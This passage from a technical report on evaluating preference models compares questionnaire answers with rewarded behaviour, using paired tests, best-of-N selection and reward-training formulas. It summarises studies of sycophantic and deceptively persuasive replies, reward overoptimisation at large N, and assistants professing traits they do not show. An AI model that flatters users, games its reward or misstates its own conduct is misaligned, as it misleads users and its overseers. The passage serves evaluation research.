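Each trait has a questionnaire score and a behavioural score. The behavioural score is the average difference between the preference model's scores for replies that display the trait and its scores for the matched replies. The tester can correlate the questionnaire and behavioural scores across many traits in one model. The tester can also correlate them across many models for one trait, after standardising each model's scores.

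A handful of traits is too few for a reliable comparison between professed traits and rewarded behaviour. Five traits can be ranked in 120 orders, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal between the two rankings gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Even with twenty traits, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77.

A high correlation can also be misleading. If the list mixes kind traits with cruel ones, a model that favours anything pleasant will produce a high correlation even if it doesn't distinguish one pleasant trait from another. The tester can check for this by having people rate how desirable each trait is, then measuring the correlation among traits with similar ratings.

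Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and the behavioural test 0.6, the expected correlation is at most $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.65, even if the model rewards each trait equally in both. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of each test's reliability.

### Self-report and behaviour in language models

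Researchers have compared professed traits with behaviour in language models that write their own answers. *The Personality Illusion* covers 12 instruction-tuned models, including small Llama and Qwen models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals).

The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another measured whether they linked the names of social groups with good or bad words. In a third, they answered factual questions, and the researchers recorded their confidence twice to see whether it matched their accuracy and stayed the same on review. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a conflicting opinion from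 the user.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Only 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. Prompts that described an agreeable persona clearly raised self-reported agreeableness, but sycophancy only weakly and inconsistently predicted whether a model had received such a prompt.

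The comparison is demanding because some of the expected links are indirect, such as that an extravert should take more risks with the cards. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to ordinary use in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They took 104 real requests for advice, opinions and ideas, each with five plausible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, and these ratings linked many of the replies to particular values and personality traits. The researchers measured how probable each reply was under eight open language models and compared the resulting profiles with questionnaire results.

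Two questionnaires on the same values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two personality questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.77. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31. Each personality ranking contains just five traits, so the results for single models are very noisy, but the difference held across the eight models and under two ways of handling length. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the low correlations don't simply mean that the two tests measure unrelated things.

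Song and colleagues' explanation is that obvious clues in questionnaire items let a language model recognise the trait being measured and give a consistent, socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote items to hide the clues, the answers became less consistent. A preference model could respond to the same clues by giving high scores to whichever answer sounds virtuous.

### Why the result may not transfer to a model that grades

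These findings don't establish that preference models have the same gap. A language model plays the card game or gives in to the user, whereas a preference model only grades existing replies. *The Personality Illusion* also fitted a separate regression for each language model, so it relied on differences between repeated runs of the same model. A scalar preference model shows no such differences, so a tester would have to look for the correlation across traits or models instead.

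The gap between professed traits and rewarded behaviour could be smaller in a preference model because one network scores both kinds of reply in the same way. It could also be larger, because the scores for professed traits may depend more on the base model than the scores for behaviour do.

Song and colleagues' design is easier to adapt than the card game, because their replies already exist. A tester could replace each reply's probability with its reward score and calculate

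$$B_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s \in S_c}\left(\bar r_{c,s} - \bar r_s\right)$$

where $S_c$ is the set of requests that have at least one reply linked to trait $c$, $\bar r_{c,s}$ is the average score of those replies to request $s$, and $\bar r_s$ is the average score of all five replies to it. The subtraction removes each request's own constant. The replies would still need blind checks, since a person may identify with a reply that doesn't visibly display the trait.

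### What preference models reward in matched replies

The most direct behavioural evidence on preference models concerns style more than character. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They made 100 pairs of replies for each feature by the double-rewrite method and collected three human judgements per pair. They scored the pairs with four scalar models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's data.

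Averaged across the five features, the preference models disagreed with most human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, because the models favoured both much more than people did. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked them too.

In the sycophancy pairs, the user's request expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The preference models chose the sycophantic reply slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two judges who each picked the sycophantic reply at random half the time. The models therefore chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, although some of the disagreement must come from noise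 in the three-person votes.

By contrast, the general language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time. A tester therefore can't assume that a scalar model and a generative judge reward the same behaviour.

*One Bias After Another* tests five scalar preference models on questions with known answers: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. In the sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer before the model scores the options. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so a model unaffected by the suggestions would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

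| Model | Favours a wrong answer the user suggests | Favours a right answer the user suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The Allen Institute model followed nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa model's results are harder to interpret. It had ranked the answers to all these questions correctly without a suggestion, but a correct suggestion reduced its accuracy to 60.2%. The extra text seems to have disrupted its rankings in general, which may account for some of its apparent sycophancy. A prompt that mentions an answer without endorsing it would help to separate sycophancy from this disruption.

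To test for a length bias, the researchers compared correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then made the correct ones much wordier. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy solutions, while several newer models scored them low enough that shorter wrong answers ranked higher more often. A tester who assumes every preference model favours long replies could therefore correct for length in the wrong direction.

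All five models also favoured a direct wrong answer over the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. A questionnaire might measure willingness to admit uncertainty with the statement "I tell people when I'm unsure". If these models scored "Yes" highly, they would reward an assistant for claiming a behaviour they penalise.

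The order of the options also had an effect of between 2% and 28%, depending on the model and position. The bias appeared whether the options were in running text or in multiple-choice questions, so paired replies that list several suggestions should present them in the same order.

The researchers tried to remove each bias by finding a direction for it in the model's internal activations and subtracting that direction. This reduced the length, uncertainty and order biases in many cases. They couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. The models may have no separate preference for flattery that a single trait score could capture.

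### Agreement when the user is right

Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the user is right. A behavioural test that counts every agreeable reply as sycophantic would penalise a model even when the agreeable replies it favours are accurate.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined this distinction in three sets of human preference data. They used a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of 299 checked examples.

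In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that both replies were equally agreeable.

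These averages combine types of claim with very different results. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result is evidence that people rewarded undeserved agreement on these topics. The HH-RLHF results suggest that much of the preference for agreement in that dataset came from cases where the user deserved it.

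A preference model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong, if most of the users in the data were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train preference models on these labels, so their study doesn't show whether this happens.

The researchers did find a related problem with generative judges. Claude Opus wrote scoring instructions for desirable traits, and its instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that validate the user's views. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised one of 20 traits or its opposite. Copies trained to show the traits agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The researchers had picked traits that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas traits chosen at random had mixed effects.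 Still, a trait that sounds good in a questionnaire can lead a judge to reward flattery.

Many personal questions have no factual answer to check against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other users vote. Forum users blamed one person for leaving rubbish in a park that had no bins, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". In cases where the forum had blamed the person asking, eight language models sided with that person 42% of the time on average. A tester could use such votes to decide which replies count as flattery, though forum users are not a representative sample.

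### Finding features that nobody thought to test

Questionnaires and paired tests both start with a list of traits, so neither can find a preference that isn't on the list. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to look for such preferences. Their explainer reads two replies that a preference model has scored and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference in scores.

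To test each suggestion, the researchers have another language model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. They use the suggestions that pass both tests to train the explainer further. On new pairs, the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o's suggestions about the same preference model. More than half still failed at least one test, either because the suggestion was wrong or because the rewriting didn't isolate the behaviour, so the method is better for generating candidates than for settling what a model favours.

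The researchers identified six suspicious features from just 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral preference model. These included repeating the user's details back to them and adding related uses that the user hadn't asked about. Neither is an obvious choice for a personality questionnaire, but repeating a user's details and feelings could make an assistant seem attentive without improving its advice.

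The Mistral model also appeared to favour precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", whereas the models in *One Bias After Another* penalised "I'm not entirely sure". The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but exact figures may sound more expert than a plain admission of doubt. A tester who treats both as humility could find it rewarded or penalised, depending on the wording.

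The two-way test by He and colleagues shows that a feature affects the score, but it doesn't show that rewarding the feature is a mistake, because users may want, for example, a friendlier reply. Once the explainer has found a feature, the tester can build matched pairs of replies and ask people which they prefer.

### The case for questionnaires

The usual argument for questionnaires is that they are inexpensive. Forty statements with two answers each require only 80 scores, and the tester can reuse the format for other traits. Behavioural tests can be inexpensive too. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for each human judgement on most of their features, or about $300 for 100 pairs. Designing realistic requests and checking that the replies differ only in the intended trait probably takes more effort than collecting the judgements.

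Questionnaires can also isolate a trait more cleanly than essay reviews can. "Yes" and "No" are almost the same length and contain no advice, so neither can score higher by being more helpful, whereas two reviews can differ in many ways that a tester fails to notice. But questionnaire items isolate the trait by leaving out the competing considerations that affect scores in ordinary use. A model might favour candour when nothing else is at stake, yet score a warmer review above a more candid one.

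The strongest defence of these questionnaires is that professed traits matter in their own right. Users ask assistants what they are like, and an assistant trained with a preference model that rewards "No, I don't flatter people" may learn to say so. If that assistant does flatter people, its denial is false, and a behavioural test alone would miss that. *The Personality Illusion* found that instruction-tuned versions of six language models described themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than the versions with only pretraining. This gives some support to the idea that preference models shape professed traits, but the support is indirect because the versions differ by several kinds of training and the researchers didn't measure any preference model's scores.

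A search found no studies that compare questionnaire scores with rewarded behaviour in the same preference models, although some may exist. Yang gave seven models both opinion surveys and tests of stereotyping, but the two measured different things. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes preference models trained to favour agreement with Perez and colleagues' statements about agreeableness. The models were then tested on reworded answers to other statements of the same kind, which doesn't show whether they would favour agreeable behaviour.

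Bharadwaj and colleagues have published their code and data, so a tester could add the missing questionnaire by writing statements about flattery, jargon and vagueness and scoring them with the same four models. Three traits and four closely related models would be too few for a reliable correlation, but they would be enough to show whether a model can favour "No, I don't use unnecessary jargon" and still reward jargon in responses.

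## Using best-of-N sampling to see what the preference model selects

Matched replies show how a preference model scores a difference that the tester has built in. A policy's own replies to a request differ in many ways at once, and a preference for flattery may affect their scores much less than a preference for accuracy or detail. Best-of-N sampling shows which of these replies the preference model scores highest overall.

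### The procedure

The tester starts with a few hundred open-ended requests that give the trait a chance to appear, such as requests for advice or for comments on a draft. The steps for each request are:

1. Draw N replies from a policy, with enough randomness in the sampling that the replies differ.
2. Score all N with the preference model and select the highest.
3. Shuffle the replies, hide the scores, and have a rater judge whether each reply displays the trait.
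4. Compare the selected reply with a random pick from the same N.

Using the same N replies for the comparison keeps the request and the policy constant. If the rater has judged all N, the share that display the trait is a better baseline than a random pick, because it has the same expected value and less noise. Sixteen is an ordinary choice for N. For example, *RewardBench 2* (2025) had 113 preference models choose among 16 replies from one fixed policy.

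The method uses only the ranking of the replies, so the tester can compare preference models without standardising their scores. A generative judge can choose among 16 replies in a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons, or 30 if the tester shows it each pair in both orders.

### What selection does to a rate of 10%

Suppose 10% of a policy's replies to each request are flattering, and N is 16. If flattery is unrelated to the score, 10% of the selected replies will be flattering. If every flattering reply outscores every other reply, the selected reply is flattering whenever the 16 include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If every flattering reply scores below the rest, the selected reply is flattering only when all 16 are, which practically never happens.

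Real preference models will usually fall between these extremes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the change in the rate:

$$\text{change} = N\,\text{Cov}\left(g,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a reply that displays the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. $U$ is the reply's quantile, the share of the policy's replies to that request that score no higher. The covariance is positive if trait replies have a higher average $U^{N-1}$ than other replies. At N = 16, $U^{N-1}$ is 0.86 for a reply at the 99th percentile, 0.21 at the 90th and 0.00003 at the median, so the covariance depends almost entirely on which replies score near the top.

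A paired test gives every reply equal weight, so it can disagree with best-of-N sampling even when both methods work properly. Suppose flattering replies have the same average score as other replies, but their scores vary 1.5 times as much, perhaps because flattery is sometimes charming and sometimes grating. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, each kind of reply wins half of the random pairings. But if 10% of replies are flattering, best-of-16 sampling would select a flattering one about 20% of the time.

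### How far selection moves the replies

Larger values of N select more strongly. Researchers usually measure the strength with the KL divergence between the selected replies and the policy's ordinary ones, the same quantity that penalises drift in reinforcement learning. The usual expression is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the expression gives about 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 7.32 nats for N = 4,096.

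Selection multiplies the probability of a reply at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. At N = 16, the best reply becomes 16 times as likely and the median reply about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected replies. The factor $N$ contributes log 16, or 2.77, and the factor $u^{N-1}$ contributes an average of −15/16, or −0.94.

This derivation treats quantiles as continuous, so it assumes that no two replies tie and that the policy never writes the same reply twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the expression is only an upper bound for a policy with finitely many possible replies. If $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely reply, the true divergence is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ below the bound. For N = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in a million,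 that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the expression is accurate for long, varied replies. If $\delta$ is 1%, the possible shortfall is 4.8 nats, which is more than the expression itself, so the guarantee is useless. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently, along with bounds on other measures of divergence.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that has two equally likely replies. Selection can raise a reply's probability from 50% to at most 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. A tester therefore shouldn't report 1.84 nats for a policy that answers questionnaire items with "Yes" or "No". The covariance formula also works only when repeated replies are rare. For this two-reply policy and N = 3, it would give the better reply a selection rate of 106%.

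The divergence measures how strongly the tester selected and doesn't depend on the trait. A preference model that scored replies by counting commas, with some rule for breaking ties, would give the same divergence, 1.84 nats, at N = 16.

### The Claude 2 preference model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this use of best-of-N sampling in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The preference model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

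In one of their experiments, that preference model scored replies in pairs but was not used to select them. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty using the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. They then compared the scores of sycophantic replies, which agreed with the user, and truthful replies. When the truthful reply only corrected the user, as in "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

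The sycophantic replies in this test were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness to write a deceptive paragraph, sampled 4,096 replies, and kept the one that scored highest under a separate preference model used to train that version. The 95% and 45% therefore measure how the Claude 2 preference model scores skilled deception, which an ordinary policy might rarely write.

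The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for sycophancy because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single sentence. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the truthful explanations less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

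A separate experiment did use the Claude 2 preference model for selection. The researchers drew 32 ordinary replies per prompt from the helpful-only model and selected the best of N for N from 1 to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: whether the assistant's answers shifted towards the user's suggestion, whether it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and whether its comments on an argument depended on whether the user liked it. The first two fell as N rose, so the preference model selected against them relative to random replies from the helpful-only model.

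The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation given to the preference model. The model then consistently selected less sycophantic replies. This shows that the model could have selected against sycophancy more strongly without the request, but it does not show that the model favoured sycophancy. A model with no preference either way would also have selected more sycophantic replies than one prompted for truthful answers.

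The researchers then made the task harder by prompting the helpful-only model to deceive and drawing 4,096 replies for each misconception. This time the Claude 2 preference model chose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it selected were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always chose a truthful reply when there was one. A truthful reply was therefore available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the preference model selected one for about a third of those.

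Claude 2 judged whether each reply refuted the misconception. Because Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with the preference model under test, the two could share some errors. Claude 2 also had only two options, so an evasive reply counted as sycophantic.

An analysis of human preferences in the same paper helps to explain the mixed results. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. A preference model trained on such data could reward both features, and the replies available would determine which one decided the selection.

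### Later results on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested this dependence on the prompt. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open preference models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

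The researchers then ran best-of-N sampling with a different policy, which received no instruction to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the others. A single average over all prompts would have hidden these opposite trends, so a tester should report results by type of prompt as well as overall.

This is fairly good evidence that a fixed comparison can predict the direction of selection, since the scores and the selection came from different sets of replies. But both sets answered the same questions and were measured for the same behaviour, whereas a questionnaire would have to predict behaviour from a claim. The instructions may also have changed the style of the replies. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference in scores could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, and they didn't control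 for length.

*RewardBench 2* also found that a fixed test can predict selection. Preference models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they selected from 16 candidates. Again, the two measures were closely related, because both mostly reward answering correctly and following instructions.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) adds a sycophancy penalty to the reward used in best-of-N sampling. The penalty comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect sycophancy from a network's internal activations. Adding it reduced sycophancy, so the pools must have contained replies that were less sycophantic than those the original reward selected. As with the modified Claude 2 model, this doesn't show that the original reward favoured sycophancy.

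### Scoring errors at large N

Selecting from more replies gives a preference model more opportunities to make a mistake. If it gives far too high a score to one reply in a thousand, such a reply will rarely appear among 16 but will almost always appear among 4,096.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" preference model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller proxy models, whose scores were then used for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. With enough optimisation against a proxy, the gold score began to fall. Best-of-N sampling improved the gold score, and later reduced it, at smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did.

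True quality doesn't always fall as selection grows stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the shape of the quality curve to the highest-scoring correct and incorrect replies. If the scores of both kinds of reply follow bell curves, quality can eventually fall when the incorrect replies' scores vary widely.

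The same thing can happen to a trait. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering and always score 1. Of the rest, 95% score 0, and 5% contain a formatting quirk that makes the preference model wrongly score them 3.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Selected replies that are flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 40% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 5% |

In a random pairing, the flattering reply would win 95% of the time. A tester who used only N = 64 would conclude that the model selects against flattery, when the quirk had only displaced it. Plotting the share of flattering replies at several values of N shows the change of direction.

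A single pool of replies per prompt is enough to estimate the curve at every N up to the pool's size. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's report on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes how to do this by averaging over all the subsets of N replies in the pool. With 64 replies and N = 16, for instance, the highest-scoring reply is in a quarter of the subsets, so its trait rating has a weight of 25%. The second-highest is the top scorer in another 19%. The estimates become noisy as N approaches the size of the pool, because they then depend on a single reply per prompt.

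*WebGPT* also uses a second preference model, trained on separate data, to evaluate the selected answers. If the first model's scores keep rising with N while the second model's scores flatten or fall, the first model is probably selecting answers that it overrates. Agreement between the two is less informative, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The tester should therefore also read some of the replies selected at the largest N.

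### Traits the policy rarely displays

Best-of-N sampling can't reveal a preference for something the policy never writes, and rare replies pose a similar problem. If one reply in a thousand is flattering, only 1.6% of pools of 16 will contain a flattering reply, so even a preference model that always selected one when it could would appear to have almost no preference for flattery.

A similar problem occurs when the policy nearly always displays a trait, because selection can barely increase it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after instruction tuning but before any preference training. On a benchmark where users state their opinions, the models already sided with the user in 80% to 92% of replies. Selection could raise a rate of 92% by at most 8 percentage points.

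An average of 10% can also mislead, because it might mean that every request produces a flattering reply 10% of the time, or that one request in ten always does and the others never do. In the second case all the replies to a request are alike, so no preference model could change the rate. The tester should therefore report the share of pools with at least one trait reply, which is the highest rate selection could reach, and the share in which every reply displays the trait, which is the lowest. If the pools average 10%, the highest possible rate is 81%, and the selected replies reach 40%, then the preference model has raised the rate by 30 of a possible 71 percentage points.

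Using several policies helps, especially if some display the trait more often. Another option is to instruct one policy to show the trait in half its replies. This guarantees enough trait replies, but the instruction can also change tone and length, as it may have in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. If the trait rate rises only in the instructed pools, the change in tone or length may be the cause.

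### Length, fluency and correctness

A trait can become more common because the preference model favours another feature that occurs with it. For instance, sociable replies may be longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models favoured the more verbose reply in 60.1% of their pairs and the more structured one in 89.5%.

One easy check is to select the longest of the 16 replies, regardless of score. If this raises sociability from 10% to 25% and selecting by the preference model's score raises it to 27%, length could explain nearly all of the increase. The tester can also select by number of list items or by a fluency rating.

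Correctness needs a different check, in which the tester uses questions with known answers and discards the incorrect replies before selecting. If flattery rises when selecting from all 16 replies but not when selecting from only the correct ones, the preference model was probably choosing flattering replies because they were more often correct. Discarding replies makes the pools smaller, so the baseline and the highest possible rate have to be calculated from the remaining replies.

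For open-ended advice, which has no answer key, the tester can take the selected replies that display the trait, write matched versions of each with and without it, and score them as in a paired test. If removing the trait barely changes the score, the preference model selected the reply for another reason. The original result still describes what the preference model selects from that policy, and users will encounter the flattery whatever caused the selection.

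### Checking the trait rater

Hiding the scores keeps them from influencing the rater, but the rater can still make mistakes. Suppose a rater correctly labels 90% of the replies that show the trait and 90% of those that don't. A true rise from 10% to 81% would then appear as a rise from 18% to 75%. Such errors make the effect look smaller but don't reverse it.

Rater error is more serious if the rater and the preference model respond to the same irrelevant feature. If a language model rates long replies as warmer, and the preference model favours long replies, selection will appear to increase warmth even if the true rate of warm replies stays at 10%. People should therefore check samples of both selected and unselected replies, so the tester can compare the rater's error rates in the two groups. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites the concern that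 researchers typically use automated judges for sycophancy without validating them against human perception.

The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to separate justified agreement from sycophancy is a useful example to follow. Besides comparing it with the human labels described earlier, the researchers tested it on 99 difficult cases that they had kept out of its examples, and it matched the experts' judgements on 92.9% of them. They also repeated their main comparison with two other graders, and the results went in the same direction.

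The number of requests matters more than the number of replies, because the 16 replies to one request aren't independent tests. With 200 requests and a selected rate of 18%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 18% from 10% but not from 15%.

### Comparing selection with the questionnaire

A questionnaire can detect a preference for a claim that the policy would almost never make, because the tester supplies the answers. It can also detect a weak preference, because the items leave out most competing considerations. Best-of-N sampling measures the combined effect of everything the preference model rewards, in replies that a policy writes. It can miss a preference if the policy's replies vary too little or if other features nearly always determine which reply is selected.

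Unlike exhaustive token search, best-of-N sampling is limited to one policy's habits, but it can assess whole replies.

The table gives suggested interpretations for four combinations of sociability results, assuming that 10% of the policy's replies are sociable and that most pools contain at least one sociable reply.

| Answer the questionnaire favours | Sociable replies after selection | Likely explanation | Next step |
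|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I'm sociable" | 40% | The model favours both the claim and the behaviour, or a pleasant tone in both | Score matched replies with the same tone |
| "Yes, I'm sociable" | 10% | The model favours only the claim, or other features decide the winner | Select among replies of equal length and quality |
| "No, I'm not" | 40% | The model rewards sociable behaviour but penalises a false claim by an AI, or the sociable replies are longer | Reword the claim so that an AI can truthfully make it, and select by length alone |
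| "Yes, I'm sociable" | 2% | The model penalises the behaviour it favours an assistant for claiming, or sociable replies are less useful | Remove the sociable remarks from some replies and rescore them |

When the questionnaire and the sampled behaviour disagree, the tester can often find out why by running best-of-N sampling on a question such as "What are you like to talk to?" The replies are still claims about the assistant, but the policy writes them freely, so they aren't limited to agreeing or disagreeing. If selection favours replies that describe the assistant as sociable but not replies that are sociable, the disagreement is between claims and behaviour. If it doesn't favour the descriptions either, the questionnaire result probably depended on the answers the tester supplied.

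Some of the necessary data may already be available. Yang gave opinion surveys to Beaver, Starling and UltraRM, and the sycophancy studies used best-of-N sampling with preference models of the same names. The surveys measured political and social opinions rather than agreement with users, so the results can't be compared directly. A tester could use those models to score agreement and disagreement with statements such as "I tell people when they are wrong", then compare the score gaps with the replies the models select when a user is mistaken.

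## Checking the score against a model trained on the rewards

Developers mainly use preference models to train policies, but best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The strongest test of a questionnaire is therefore to score the preference model, train a policy on its rewards, and check whether the scores predicted how the policy's traits changed. If they did, a developer could screen preference models before paying for a training run, which can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

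### What the formula predicts

The ideal solution to reward training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. If $\pi^*$ is the resulting policy, the training objective for a prompt $x$ can be rewritten as

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z_x - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

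For any two replies to a prompt, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by $\exp(g/\beta)$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 3,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows the effect on a policy that gives only those two answers.

| "Yes" before training | "Yes" after, $\beta$ = 1 | "Yes" after, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
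|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 20% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 75% |

With a weak penalty, the ideal policy turns a predicted 69% preference for "Yes" among annotators into near-certainty.

Shapira et al. and Christian et al. define $\beta$ the other way round, weighting the penalty by $1/\beta$ and multiplying by $\exp(\beta r)$. In their notation, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a gap of 0.8 multiply the odds by only 1.08, so anyone comparing results needs to check which convention a paper uses.

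For free replies, a single trait score can't always predict whether the trait becomes more or less common, because the direction of change can depend on the strength of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues show that a trait becomes more common on a prompt when the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, in this section's notation, is higher for replies with the trait than for the rest. Suppose 10% of replies are sociable, and that 99% of those score 0 and 1% score 3, while the other 90% of replies all score 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the sociable share falls to about 7%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it rises to nearly 100%, because the few replies that score 3 become nearly all of the replies.

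### Why this may say little about conduct

The formula applies to each prompt separately. If developers train only on requests for code, recipes and advice, the score gap on "I enjoy meeting new people" never affects the reward. Training may still change the policy's answer to that statement, because it adjusts weights that affect every prompt, but the formula doesn't give the direction or size of the change.

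Christian and colleagues claim more than the formula implies when they say a trained policy will most reflect the preference model's highest-scoring tokens. A high score for "Freedom" changes a policy's answer only if training includes a suitable prompt, or generalises to one, and the starting policy writes "Freedom" often enough for training to reinforce it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to track the opinions of Llama and Qwen models during training. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example conversations had the largest effect, and later preference training usually changed little. The researchers think this is because the chosen and rejected replies in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values. When they built comparisons whose replies differed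 in values, preference training did change the models' opinions.

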